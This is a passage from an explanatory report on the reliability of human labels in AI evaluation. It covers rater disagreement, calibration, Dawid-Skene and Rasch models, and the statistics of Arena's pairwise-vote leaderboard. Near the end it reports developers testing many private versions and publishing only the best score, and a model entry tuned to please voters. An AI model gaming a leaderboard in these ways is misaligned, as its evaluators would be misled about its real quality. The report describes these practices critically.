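Under the self-judged truth, a rater one standard deviation above average has about a 21 per cent chance of rejecting their own explanation, and a rater one standard deviation below has about a 2 per cent chance. Some raters may have been careless in the first round, or more self-critical in the second. Neither would mean that they interpreted the items differently. Different interpretations would appear in the interaction between raters and items, which this model leaves out. The tiny figure for items is also uncertain, because raters rejected only about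 220 of their own explanations, fewer than one for every two items.

Four raters are too few to estimate precisely how much raters differ. Even if each rater's tendency were known exactly and the tendencies were normally distributed, the standard deviation of 1.19 would have a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.7 to 4.4. The standard deviation of 0.30 under the consensus truth would have an interval of about 0.2 to 1.1, so even there raters could vary more than items.

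The "trials" are two ways of scoring the same labels, not separate occasions. Chew and colleagues scored each label once by whether it matched the consensus and once with an adjustment for whether the rater still accepted the explanation. The adjusted score counts a label that differs from the consensus as correct if the rater later rejected the explanation. The 0.22 therefore reflects a difference between two scoring rules and does not show how much a rater's labels change from day to day.

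The effect of ambiguity is partly built into its definition. Chew and colleagues call an item ambiguous if at least one rater accepted an explanation for each of two or more different labels. Such an item must have at least one label that differs from the consensus. On other items, a label can differ from the consensus only if everybody later rejected its explanation, including the person who wrote it. Ambiguous items therefore almost inevitably have more errors. The lower odds of self-rejection arise in a similar way, because a rater who stands by an unusual label helps make the item count as ambiguous. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that they derived ambiguity from the labels and that it need not cause errors. Features they measured from the text itself, such as sentence length and shared words, predicted almost nothing.

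A further model predicts whether one rater, as judge, accepts an explanation by another, the labeller. By Chew and colleagues' own criterion, a single truth should make the variance between items much larger than the rest. Several truths should make the variances for labellers and for particular pairs of labeller and judge much larger than the variance for items. They found these variances:

| Source | Variance |
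|---|---|
| Judges | 1.16 |
| Items | 0.94 |
| Pairs of labeller and judge | 0.23 |
| Labellers | 0.02 |

The results do not clearly support either a single truth or several truths. Items vary about four times as much as pairs, which does not fit the pattern for several truths. The variance between judges is too large for the single-truth pattern, but it may only mean that some people accept explanations more readily than others. The 16 pairs also include each rater judging their own work, so if raters favour their own explanations, that would increase the variance between pairs.

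Chew and colleagues warn that variation between pairs does not prove that there are several truths. Two raters may agree because they had the same training or share a shortcut, such as relying on words that the two statements have in common. Experts may also agree with one another and disagree with novices. Chew and colleagues add that small designs can fail to separate the components, and that they tested only one task and had no information about raters' expertise or tiredness. The choice of items also matters, because Weber-Genzel and colleagues drew them from a collection selected for disagreement.

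Unclear instructions can also produce lasting differences, as with the rule about medical advice. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) lists incomplete guidelines, uncertain sentence meanings and raters' behaviour among the sources of disagreement in this task.

### Looking for two groups of answers

More raters allow a more direct test on each item. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, asked 50 crowd workers to judge each of about 500 pairs of statements with a slider running from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After removing unreliable raters and adjusting for differences in how people used the slider, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

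If a sentence pair has one true answer and raters only make random errors, the ratings should form a single peak. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted one model with a single peak and another that allowed several, then tested both on ten held-back ratings. Most pairs needed only one peak. About 20 per cent had a substantial second peak, and the extra peaks generally helped to predict the held-back ratings. For example, raters split over whether swatting something necessarily means hitting it with force.

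Missing context might have caused these splits, so Pavlick and Kwiatkowski ran another experiment in which raters saw single words, sentences or paragraphs. Disagreement increased with more context, from a variance of 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Longer texts are more tiring to judge, which could explain some of the increase.

This is better evidence of lasting disagreement than the analysis of four raters, and it suggests asking the question about individual items instead of a whole task. But two peaks don't prove that both answers are right. If a third of raters misread a sentence in the same way, their mistake will also form a second peak and reappear in new ratings. Asking raters for reasons, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues did, can help identify such mistakes.

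### What to fix

How a company should handle variation between raters depends on what it wants to measure. If it wants everyone to apply one safety policy, Chew and colleagues recommend screening raters for expertise and having them practise on shared examples. If it wants to know how users differ, training raters to agree would remove those differences, so it should recruit a more varied group. Momentary noise is unwanted in both cases. The table combines Chew and colleagues' advice with lessons from the other studies.

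| Large component | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Items, in a model of ratings | The replies really differ | Usually nothing, but check a sample on another date |
| Items, in a model of errors | Some replies are hard for everyone | Clarify the guidelines, restore missing context, or keep several labels |
| Raters | Some are stricter or know less | Train them on shared examples, and have each rater judge every system |
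| Raters and items together | Raters interpret particular replies differently | Ask for reasons and test a clearer rule; if the split remains, report it |
| Raters and systems together | Raters reward different features, such as length | Recruit more raters, and compare answers of similar length |
| Occasions | Events or changing opinions affect everyone | Collect labels on several dates |
| Momentary noise | Tiredness or slips | Shorten sessions, add breaks and average more labels |

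## Reference labels and ways of combining votes

To find a bias that all its raters share, the chatbot company has to compare its labels with a reference from outside the pool.

### Calibration and its chain

Metrologists call this comparison calibration. *Metrological Traceability Frequently Asked Questions and NIST Policy* (Possolo, Bruce and Watters, 2021) divides it into two steps. A laboratory first compares an instrument's readings with standards of known value and uncertainty, then uses the relation it finds to correct later readings. The cook did both with the certified 500-gram weight. The weight's manufacturer had presumably compared it with a better weight, and so on up to a national or international standard.

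The VIM entry *2.41 metrological traceability*, from JCGM, defines a result as traceable if a "documented unbroken chain of calibrations" connects it to a stated reference. Each calibration adds uncertainty. The specification of the reference must include a date, but even a traceable result can contain mistakes.

The closest thing in metrology to a safety score is a count. Possolo and colleagues explain that when a technician counts the neutrophils among 100 white blood cells, one standard defines what a neutrophil is and another assigns a value to the count. They compare the definition to a holotype, the specimen zoologists use to define a species. The company can easily count 184 replies, but it needs a standard for which replies to classify as safe. The table lists the usual candidates for that standard.

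| Reference | How the company obtains it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Planted questions | It mixes replies with known labels into the raters' work | The known answers are mostly for easy cases |
| Expert labels | Doctors or policy staff label a sample | Experts make mistakes and disagree |
| Adjudication | A senior expert or a panel settles disputed labels | Nobody reviews a wrong label on which all the raters agreed |
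| Later outcomes | It finds out what happened to the user | Few outcomes become known, and luck affects them |

Harvey and colleagues note that researchers often treat expert labels as "gold", and that teams without any reference may use the majority label instead, which they call "silver".

The company could check its crowd against experts, and the experts against the people who wrote its safety policy, but the chain of comparisons would end there. The VIM allows a reference to be a measurement procedure, so the company could name the policy panel's procedure, with its version and date, as its reference. Its score would then be traceable to the panel's interpretation of the policy, which would be useful but wouldn't show that the score measures safety.

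### Errors in the reference

If every item has one right answer, at least one of two experts who disagree must be wrong, so their rate of disagreement sets a minimum for their average error rate. The ten physicians who graded answers to clinical questions disagreed on 15.9 per cent of verdicts, even though they had a reference answer, so their average error rate was at least about 8 per cent. The experts who compared work from their own occupations disagreed 29 per cent of the time, so their average error rate was at least 14.5 per cent if one piece of work was always better. The true rates could be higher, because experts can also agree on a wrong answer.

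Such mistakes distort the check on raters. If a rater and the reference are each right 95 per cent of the time and err independently, they will match on only 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5 per cent of items. If they make the same mistakes, the rater will look more accurate than they are. Small samples add uncertainty. A rater who gets 18 of 20 planted questions right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 70 to 97 per cent.

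A team that knows a rater's error rates can correct a score as the cook corrected the scale:

share flagged = false-alarm rate + (catch rate − false-alarm rate) × true share

The rater described earlier caught 90 per cent of harmful replies and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of harmless ones, and so flagged 5.85 per cent of all replies. Correcting for these error rates gives (5.85 − 5)/(90 − 5), or 1 per cent, which is the true share of harmful replies. If the team had put the false-alarm rate at 4 per cent, the answer would have been 2.2 per cent. A small calibration error can therefore double the result when the category is rare.

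*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that this correction works even if raters' errors are not independent. But it may fail if error rates vary between kinds of item. A team that measures its raters' error rates on replies about weapons cannot assume the same rates apply to replies about medicine.

### Majority vote

A majority vote needs no reference labels. If five raters each have an 80 per cent chance of being right about a reply, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 94 per cent of the time. If each has a 60 per cent chance, the figure is 68 per cent. If each has a 40 per cent chance, as on a reply that most people misjudge, it is 32 per cent, and adding raters lowers it further.

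The vote also gives a careless rater the same weight as a careful one. In *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026) compared ways of combining labels on six datasets with expert-confirmed answers. In one, 44 raters sorted 700 music clips into ten genres. The majority vote was right on 69.7 per cent of the clips, while the average rater was right 73.3 per cent of the time. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the average counts every rater equally, whereas raters who labelled more clips cast more votes. Ties must also have been common, with about four labels per clip and ten genres. Even so, methods that allow for differences in skill did much better on the same labels.

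### The Dawid-Skene model

In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating raters' errors and the correct labels together. It describes each rater with a confusion matrix, which gives the probability of each label for each possible true answer. The matrix for a rater with 95 per cent sensitivity (the share of unsafe replies called unsafe) and 95 per cent specificity (the share of safe replies called safe) looks like this:

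| | Reply is unsafe | Reply is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Rater says "unsafe" | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Rater says "safe" | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The model also has a class prior, the share of all replies that belong to each category. The prior and the matrices are unknown, so the calculation begins with a guess, often the majority vote, and then alternates between two steps.

One step estimates the true labels from the current error rates. Suppose the prior for "unsafe" is 0.2. Rater A, whose matrix is above, calls a reply unsafe. Raters B and C, who have 60 per cent sensitivity and specificity, call it safe. For each possible truth, the model multiplies the prior by the probability of each rater's label:

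unsafe: 0.2 × 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0304

safe: 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.0144

The probability that the reply is unsafe is 0.0304/(0.0304 + 0.0144), or about 0.68, although the majority says "safe". Four raters like B and C would all have to say "safe" to bring the probability below a half.

The other step re-estimates the prior and the matrices from these probabilities. The reply now counts as 0.68 of an unsafe reply and 0.32 of a safe one. Suppose the probabilities of "unsafe" add up to 25 over 100 replies, and to 22 over the replies that A called unsafe. The new prior is 25/100 = 0.25, and A's new sensitivity is 22/25 = 0.88. The calculation then re-estimates the true labels with the new values. If the other values stayed the same, the probability for the first reply would rise to 0.72. The two steps repeat until the estimates converge.

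The result is sensitive to both the estimated error rates and the prior. With the original prior, A's vote outweighs the other two only if A's sensitivity and specificity are above 90 per cent. At 85 per cent, the probability of "unsafe" is 0.39 and the model gives the majority label. A score of 18 out of 20 on planted questions could not distinguish these cases. If only 2 per cent of replies were unsafe, the same three votes would give a probability of 0.15, so a company that wants to catch rare dangers should investigate replies whose probability of being unsafe is well below 0.5.

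Labels alone also can't show whether raters are mostly right or mostly wrong. Suppose 20 per cent of replies are unsafe and raters are right 90 per cent of the time. The pattern of labels would be identical if 80 per cent were unsafe and raters were right 10 per cent of the time. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* therefore requires at least one rater who the team knows is informative. Starting from the majority vote usually leads to the sensible solution, and Wullschleger and colleagues expect the reversed one mainly when more than half the labels are wrong.

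Reference labels can supply the missing information. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) uses the same formula with error rates either counted from known answers or estimated by Dawid and Skene's method. *VGGSounder* (2025), a test of how well AI models recognise what they see and hear in videos, combines the two approaches. Its creators fixed the answers for a trusted subset using five independent labels per item, then used that subset to set each rater's starting error rates. They also credited their own experts with 50 correct labels in advance. In the GUM's terms, that credit is a Type B evaluation because it rests on confidence in the experts rather than on repeated readings.

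### Difficult items and spammers

Dawid and Skene's model assumes that a rater is equally likely to err on every item with the same true answer. GLAD, short for "generative model of labels, abilities, and difficulties", drops this assumption. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives its formula:

chance of a correct label = 1/(1 + e^(−ability × ease))

A rater with an ability of 2 has a 95 per cent chance of being right about an item with an ease of 1.5, but only 60 per cent if the ease is 0.2. A rater with a negative ability is usually wrong, so the model counts that person's votes as evidence for the opposite answer.

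GLAD gives a rater of positive ability at least a 50 per cent chance of labelling an item correctly, however hard the item is. It therefore cannot describe an item that most competent raters get wrong. The standard psychometric models for exams can describe such an item because they subtract difficulty from ability instead of multiplying. In these models, a rater with an ability of 1 has a 1/(1 + e²), or 12 per cent, chance of correctly answering an item with a difficulty of 3. Wullschleger and colleagues adapted these models to labelling tasks that have no answer key.

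MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) is a model for identifying spammers. It assumes that raters either give the right answer or "spam", which means choosing a label by habit, whatever the item. Suppose a rater is attentive 70 per cent of the time and otherwise clicks "safe". A "safe" from this rater is weak evidence, but an "unsafe" is conclusive under the model, because the rater never gives that label by habit.

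### Do the models beat a majority vote?

The table gives F1 scores from Wullschleger and colleagues, who compared each method's labels with the expert-confirmed answers.

| What raters labelled | Labels per item | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | GLAD | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos of similar-looking animals | 5.0 | 0.812 | 0.843 | 0.824 | 0.823 |
| Genres of music clips | 4.2 | 0.694 | 0.771 | 0.788 | 0.798 |
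| Sentiment of film reviews | 5.6 | 0.889 | 0.915 | 0.918 | 0.916 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 10.0 | 0.917 | 0.929 | 0.926 | 0.922 |
| Everyday photos, many labels each | 51.4 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.993 |
| Everyday photos, few labels each | 3.0 | 0.912 | 0.908 | 0.912 | 0.911 |

The models clearly helped on the first three datasets. On the fourth, the gains were small enough to be due to chance, and with 51 labels per photo there was almost nothing left to improve. With three labels per photo, Dawid-Skene did slightly worse than the majority vote. A likely reason is that a confusion matrix for ten categories contains 90 error rates, and the average rater had supplied only about 200 labels for estimating them. The adapted exam models had the best score on four of the six datasets, but by small margins.

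The models are more useful when some raters are unreliable. When Wullschleger and colleagues replaced the labels from up to half the raters of animal photos with random labels, the models' advantage over the majority vote grew with the number of raters affected. In simulations for *STABLEVAL* (2026), majority voting deteriorated sharply when up to 40 per cent of raters were adversarial, while Dawid-Skene had the smallest error.

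Better labels sometimes improve the systems trained on them only slightly. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) trained programs on simulated votes. Combining the votes with Dawid-Skene instead of majority voting raised the F1 score of one kind of program by 1.2 to 1.8 points, but changed the score of a simpler kind by less than a point.

*Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) cites earlier studies in which the simple vote beat Dawid-Skene and GLAD with 10 to 20 fairly good raters, because the models overfitted to noise. The results in the table support a weaker claim, that the vote catches up with the models as good labels accumulate but does not overtake them.

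### How far to believe the probabilities

A model's probabilities are calibrated if, for example, answers given a probability of 0.8 are right 80 per cent of the time. Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, checked calibration on 39 datasets labelled by people. Vote shares were underconfident when used as probabilities, while Dawid-Skene and GLAD were overconfident. The average gap between the stated probability and the share of correct answers was 12.0 percentage points for vote shares, 13.6 for Dawid-Skene and 13.7 for GLAD.

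When raters are good, the majority's vote share understates the probability that the majority is right. If five independent raters are each right 80 per cent of the time and split four to one between two answers that were equally likely beforehand, the majority's vote share is 80 per cent but its probability of being right is 98 per cent. The models get this higher figure by multiplying the evidence from each vote, so they overstate the probability if raters' errors are related.

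Singer and colleagues corrected the probabilities with temperature scaling, which raises the odds to the power 1/T, where T is fitted on items with reference labels. With T = 2, the 0.68 in the worked example would fall to 0.59, which leaves the verdict unchanged. Scaling cut the average gap to 5.9 points for Dawid-Skene and 6.1 for GLAD, but only to 10.6 for vote shares. The models can run without reference labels, but a team still needs some to check how far to trust their probabilities.

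### A consensus is not a true value

Welty and colleagues' objection to treating a majority vote as the true value also applies to the more elaborate models. In Dawid and Skene's model, the "true label" is the hidden category that best explains the pattern of agreement, so a rater's estimated accuracy is their agreement with a weighted consensus.

Suppose three of five raters judge medical replies by their confident tone, so all three give the same wrong answer on 20 per cent of replies. The other two check the facts and are each right 95 per cent of the time. The three always form a majority, so the majority vote is right 80 per cent of the time. Starting from that vote, Dawid and Skene's method estimates that the three are always right and the two careful raters are right only 77 per cent of the time, so it gives the three even more weight. The final labels are 80 per cent accurate, worse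 than those of either careful rater alone. Planted questions would expose the problem, but only if they included confident replies with wrong facts.

The method fails here because it assumes that raters err independently once the true answer is fixed. If ten raters who are each right 80 per cent of the time all say "safe", the method multiplies the odds of "safe" by 4 for each rater, or by about a million in total. If all ten used the same shortcut, their labels provide only as much evidence as one rater's, and the odds should rise only fourfold.

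Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, prove that adding voters does not always fix the errors caused by wrongly assuming that voters are independent. In one of their cases, every voter is right more often than not, yet a method that assumes independence still gets a constant share of items wrong however many voters are added, while a method that uses the true pattern of dependence gets almost none wrong. The paper is about language models as judges, but the proof also applies to people. In practice, a team would have to estimate the pattern, which is hard without reference labels.

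Majority voting makes the same assumption of independence as these models, and adds the less plausible assumption that all raters are equally good. The models can also be tested where answers are known. Wullschleger and colleagues estimated raters' abilities with and without the answer key, and the two sets of estimates were closely related on five of the six datasets. The exception was the set of photos with three labels each. Consensus can therefore be a good guide to which raters are competent.

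This evidence comes from tasks with a correct answer, such as recognising animals. *Learning from Crowds with Crowd-Kit* (2021), which introduces a widely used software package for combining labels, states that most methods for categories assume one objectively correct label per item. For subjective opinions, the package offers methods based on pairwise comparisons. If the company applied Dawid and Skene's model to the word "inspirational", the wheelchair users who found it demeaning would receive low accuracy estimates because they are outnumbered. Wullschleger and colleagues warn that their ability estimates could be biased in this way against raters with valid minority views.

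### Keeping the distribution of labels

A team can keep a soft label, which gives every category a share, instead of choosing one answer. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) tested four ways of producing one. The simplest uses the vote shares, so three votes to two become 0.60 and 0.40. The second uses the softmax function, which raises e to the number of votes for each category before calculating the shares. This turns three to two into 0.73 and 0.27, and six to four into 0.88 and 0.12. The other two use the probabilities from Dawid-Skene and MACE.

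A vote share estimates how common an opinion is in the rater pool, while a Dawid-Skene probability estimates how likely a label is to be correct. If 300 of 500 raters find a remark demeaning, the vote share is 0.60. If each rater is right 60 per cent of the time, Dawid-Skene gives "demeaning" a probability of almost exactly 1, because it treats the other 200 labels as mistakes about a single fact. A company should keep the vote shares if it wants to report a division of opinion, but use the model's probability, after checking its calibration, if it wants to know whether a dose is correct.

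Soft labels can also make a system's score more accurate when there is one right answer. If ten replies each have a 0.4 probability of being unsafe, hard labels count none of them as unsafe, although the expected number is four. *STABLEVAL* proposes scoring systems by their expected credit under such probabilities. In its simulations, this method ranked systems more accurately than majority voting when some items were hard. However, Dawid-Skene's hard labels gave the smallest error in the scores. Overconfident probabilities would remove much of the benefit because they are close to hard labels.

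Vote shares also include careless errors and spam, and they describe only the people in the rater pool. They are imprecise unless there are many raters. If three of five raters find a remark demeaning, the share of the whole pool who would agree could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent.

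## Turning ratings and pairwise votes into a scale

An average rating of 4 out of 5 has a clear meaning only if the steps between ratings are equal. In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales into four types by how much their numbers can be changed without losing information.

| Scale | What the numbers preserve | Example | Harmless change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Category | Topic of a reply | Any new set of names |
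| Ordinal | Order | Harm rated from 1 to 5 | Any renumbering that keeps the order |
| Interval | Order and relative size of differences | Temperature in Celsius | A new zero and a new unit |
| Ratio | All of these, and ratios | Mass in grams | A new unit |

Which of two chatbots has the higher average rating can depend on how the scale is numbered. If two raters both give one chatbot a 4 and give another a 5 and a 2, the first has the higher average, 4 against 3.5. Renumbering the top category from 5 to 8 keeps the ratings in the same order but raises the second chatbot's average to 5, above the first's 4. A team can rule out such reversals, without assuming equal steps between categories, if one chatbot's share of ratings at or above each level is at least as large as the other's.

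### Is quality a quantity?

Some critics doubt that rated attributes have any steps to measure. Welty and colleagues recount that physicists and psychologists disagreed strongly in the mid-twentieth century about whether anyone could measure sensations. The psychologist Joel Michell later argued that psychometricians assume, without testing, that the attributes they study are quantitative. Two rods laid end to end have a combined length, but two slightly rude replies can't be joined to make a very rude one. If degrees of helpfulness can only be ordered, a difference of 0.3 between two average ratings has no definite size, however many labels a team collects.

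Birgitta Berglund, Giovanni Rossi, Leslie Pendrill and others have responded with an approach called "measurement with persons", which treats the person as a measuring instrument. A rating is then the instrument's reading, which depends on both the thing judged and the person. The task is to separate these two influences, and Pendrill does so with Rasch models, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch.

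In the simplest Rasch model, the log-odds that a rater passes a reply equal the reply's quality minus the rater's severity. Suppose two raters judge the same 200 replies and disagree on 40. The lenient rater alone passes 30 of these, and the strict rater alone passes the other 10. Under the model, this 3-to-1 ratio equals e raised to the difference in severity, so the strict rater is more severe by ln 3, or about 1.1 units, called logits. The quality of the replies cancels out of the calculation, so if the ratio is not about 3 to 1 among both good replies and bad ones, the model is wrong for these raters.

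Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* connects Rasch models with conjoint measurement, a theory of when orderings alone can show that an attribute is quantitative. One condition is that if a lenient rater is more likely to pass reply A than reply B, a strict rater must be too. Researchers can test such conditions by estimating how often replies pass. *Models* lists several caveats, including sampling error and attributes with more than one dimension. Another is that the data don't determine the shape of the curve that turns quality into probability, and a different curve would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others.

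The reply therefore answers only part of the objection. A difference of one logit always multiplies the odds by about 2.7, but this does not prove that equal differences in logits are equal amounts of helpfulness. Raters may not even rank items in the same order. *Modeling Multi-Rates Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* groups raters by how they label racism and gives each group its own scale of severity.

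### Correcting for a harsh rater

The many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre introduced in 1989, extends the idea to ratings with several categories:

log-odds of the next higher category = system quality − item difficulty − rater severity − step threshold

The log-odds compare each rating with the one just below it, such as a 5 with a 4. The threshold measures how hard that step is, so the steps need not be equal. When raters score a single reply on several criteria, the model assigns a quality to the reply and a difficulty to each criterion.

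Suppose chatbot A has a quality of 1.0 and chatbot B has a quality of 1.5. The items have a difficulty of 0, and the four thresholds are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. A lenient rater with a severity of −0.5 judges A. The log-odds of a 5 over a 4 are 1.0 − 0 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 0, so the two ratings are equally likely. A harsh rater with a severity of 1.0 judges B, and the log-odds are 1.5 − 0 − 1.0 − 1.5 = −1, so a 5 is only 0.37 times as likely as a 4. Over all five categories, the expected rating is 4.2 for A and 3.5 for B, although B is better.

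Once the company has estimated the severities, it can calculate the rating each chatbot would have received from a rater of average severity (0). A's expected rating falls to 3.9 and B's rises to 4.2. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) uses such a "fair average" to score essays by language learners. The correction works only if the raters have judged some of the same replies or are linked through other raters. Otherwise, the company can't tell whether low ratings come from a harsh rater or a weak chatbot.

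Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied the model to news article summaries written by 19 sources, most of them AI systems. Fifteen trained raters had scored the summaries from 1 to 7 on accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. One rater was harsh and also used the middle of the scale unusually often. A system called T5 had the highest raw average among the AI systems. After the adjustment for rater effects, two systems trained on human feedback overtook T5 and the human-written summaries.

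The new ranking is less well supported than the method. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of any article they judged, so a harsh rater should have lowered every system's average by a similar amount. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, who describe their results as a proof of concept, also fitted a separate model to each system because they could not estimate a joint one. Each model has its own zero, so estimates from different models can be compared only if something links those zeros.

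Rasch models can also show whether each category of a rating scale marks a distinct level. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) studied a dataset of 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions, ranging from disrespect to calls for genocide. The genocide question originally offered five answers, but for human raters the thresholds between them were out of order. When that happens, at least one middle answer is never the most likely, however hateful the comment. The dataset's creators merged the five answers into two.

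Sachdeva and Boudol then had nine language models answer the original questions. The thresholds for the question about violence were out of order, even though Krippendorff's alpha between the models was 0.758. High agreement therefore does not show that a rating scale's thresholds are in order. To compare the scale based on people's answers with the one based on the models' answers, the researchers aligned the zeros by giving one question the same difficulty on both.

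The standard model assumes that each rater's severity stays the same and that all raters are equally consistent. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) criticises both assumptions, since raters can drift as they work through a batch or be harsher on some subjects than others. *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (2025) relaxed the first assumption by letting each rater's severity vary between scenarios when it compared a language model's scores with those from other sources. Followers of Rasch prefer to keep the model fixed and treat a poor fit as a sign that the questions, the raters or the concept need attention. This protects the meaning of the scale, but a team that keeps discarding misfitting raters may also discard a legitimate minority view.

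### From votes to a leaderboard

Pairwise votes avoid unequal steps on the rating scale and differences in severity between raters. The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, gives each system a strength and makes the log-odds of a win equal to the difference between two strengths. It has the same form as the simplest Rasch model, with an opponent in place of a rater.

The best-known leaderboard based on such votes began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena and then, in January 2026, Arena. It reports more than 82 million votes. According to its *FAQ*, Arena's ranking counts only votes cast before it reveals the systems' names.

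Arena fits a modified Bradley-Terry model to these votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. Since July 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena has also given less weight to frequent pairings so that heavily tested systems don't dominate the calculation. Tests described in Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) suggest that Bradley-Terry rankings could be accurate, but only when comparisons were spread evenly across the systems. Glicko, a rating method from e-sports, coped better with uneven numbers.

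The model gives each system a single score, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must usually beat C. Real preferences can be circular, which a single score per system cannot represent. For example, voters may prefer A to B for its code, B to C for its medical answers, and C to A for its jokes.

### How small a gap the votes can resolve

Leaderboards usually convert strengths to a scale on which 400 points correspond to odds of 10 to 1, as in chess:

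chance that A beats B = 1/(1 + 10^(−gap/400))

A gap of 20 points gives an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−0.05)), or 52.9 per cent. With n direct votes between the two systems, the 95 per cent interval for the win rate extends about 1.96 × √(0.529 × 0.471/n) either side of the estimate. This half-width must be less than 2.9 percentage points to exclude a tie, which takes about 1,160 votes.

| Gap in points | Win rate of the better system (per cent) | Direct votes needed |
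|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.7 | 18,500 |
| 10 | 51.4 | 4,600 |
| 20 | 52.9 | 1,160 |
| 50 | 57.1 | 180 |
| 100 | 64.0 | 45 |

These figures assume that votes are independent, that there are no ties, and that the observed win rate equals the true one. By chance, the observed rate will fall below the true one about half the time, so 1,160 votes give only an even chance of detecting a 20-point gap. Leaderboards also compare systems indirectly, through votes against shared opponents, but this evidence is weaker. If A and B each face a third system of similar strength instead of each other, the comparison needs about four times as many votes in total for the same precision.

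Leaderboards, like WS353, distinguish systems that are far apart much better than neighbours. In a sample ranking of ten systems from LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, those in fourth to seventh place scored between 1,074 and 1,079, with 95 per cent intervals extending 7 to 10 points either side. Arena now publishes a "rank spread" beside each position, the best and worst ranks compatible with all the systems' intervals. OpenAI's o3 came fourth in the sample, but its spread would run from second to ninth.

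### Whose preferences, and about what

More votes narrow these intervals but don't change what the votes measure. An Arena score describes the preferences of people who choose to visit the site, comparing responses to prompts they choose to type. The *FAQ* lists AI enthusiasts, students, researchers and developers among these visitors, who are not a random sample of any population.

The mix of prompts can decide the ranking. According to the changelog, only 5.5 per cent of prompts qualified for the "Expert" category when Arena introduced it in November 2025. A system that won 60 per cent of its votes on those prompts and 48 per cent on the rest would win only 48.7 per cent overall, so a hospital or law firm that chose by the overall score could pick the wrong system. The mix also changes. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from comparisons that it inserts into ordinary chats, which tend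 to involve longer and harder prompts. In metrology, this counts as a change of measuring instrument.

Those new votes also favoured the answer on the left and systems from the same company as the one the user had just been talking to. Arena corrected for both by adding terms to the Bradley-Terry model. LMSYS (2024), which then ran the leaderboard, adjusted for style in a similar way, with terms for differences in length, headings, bold text and lists. The adjusted score estimates how a system would do against opponents with the same style. The adjustment can over-correct if longer answers are also more complete, and under-correct for features it leaves out, such as a flattering tone. In August 2025 Arena went back to unadjusted scores for search systems, because style had different effects there.

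Careless votes add noise. Huang and colleagues cite a study in which replacing 10 per cent of votes with random ones could move two systems by up to five places. Arena now filters out people whose voting looks statistically abnormal and limits how often the most common prompts count, which removes about 10 per cent of votes. People can also manipulate rankings by voting dishonestly, so operators need safeguards against that too.

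### Publishing only the best score

A developer that tests many versions of a system and publishes only the highest score benefits from luck. Suppose 27 equally good versions receive 1,000 votes each. Each score has a standard error of about 11 points, so the highest of the 27 will be about 22 points too high on average.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private versions on the leaderboard before releasing Llama 4. Google, OpenAI and Amazon also tested extensively, and developers did not have to publish the scores of versions they dropped. Singh and colleagues argued that this selective publication inflated the published scores. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, received 29.7 per cent between them. In one experiment, training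 a model on more of this data raised its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and any developer could submit several versions. It estimated the gain from private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain shrank to nothing as new votes arrived. It also pointed out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a language model as judge, so the experiment did not measure human votes. Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since several of the paper's authors had submitted models to the leaderboard.

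The operator's estimate of the gain is plausible. For 50 equally good versions with 3,000 votes each, the calculation above gives about 14 points. Fresh votes remove that luck, but not the advantage of a version chosen or trained to please Arena's voters. LMArena considers this a benefit because it helps developers find their best models. That is true if a developer's customers share the voters' tastes, but otherwise the score can rise without the product improving. Llama 4 is an example of this risk, where the operator said Meta should have made clear that the version it entered was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

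Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every score, including those of private versions, but Arena has not adopted this. Its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows developers to test several unreleased versions and receive the results privately. If the developer releases one, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This addresses the risk that a version was chosen because of a lucky score, but readers still cannot see how many versions the developer tried.

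### Removing a few votes

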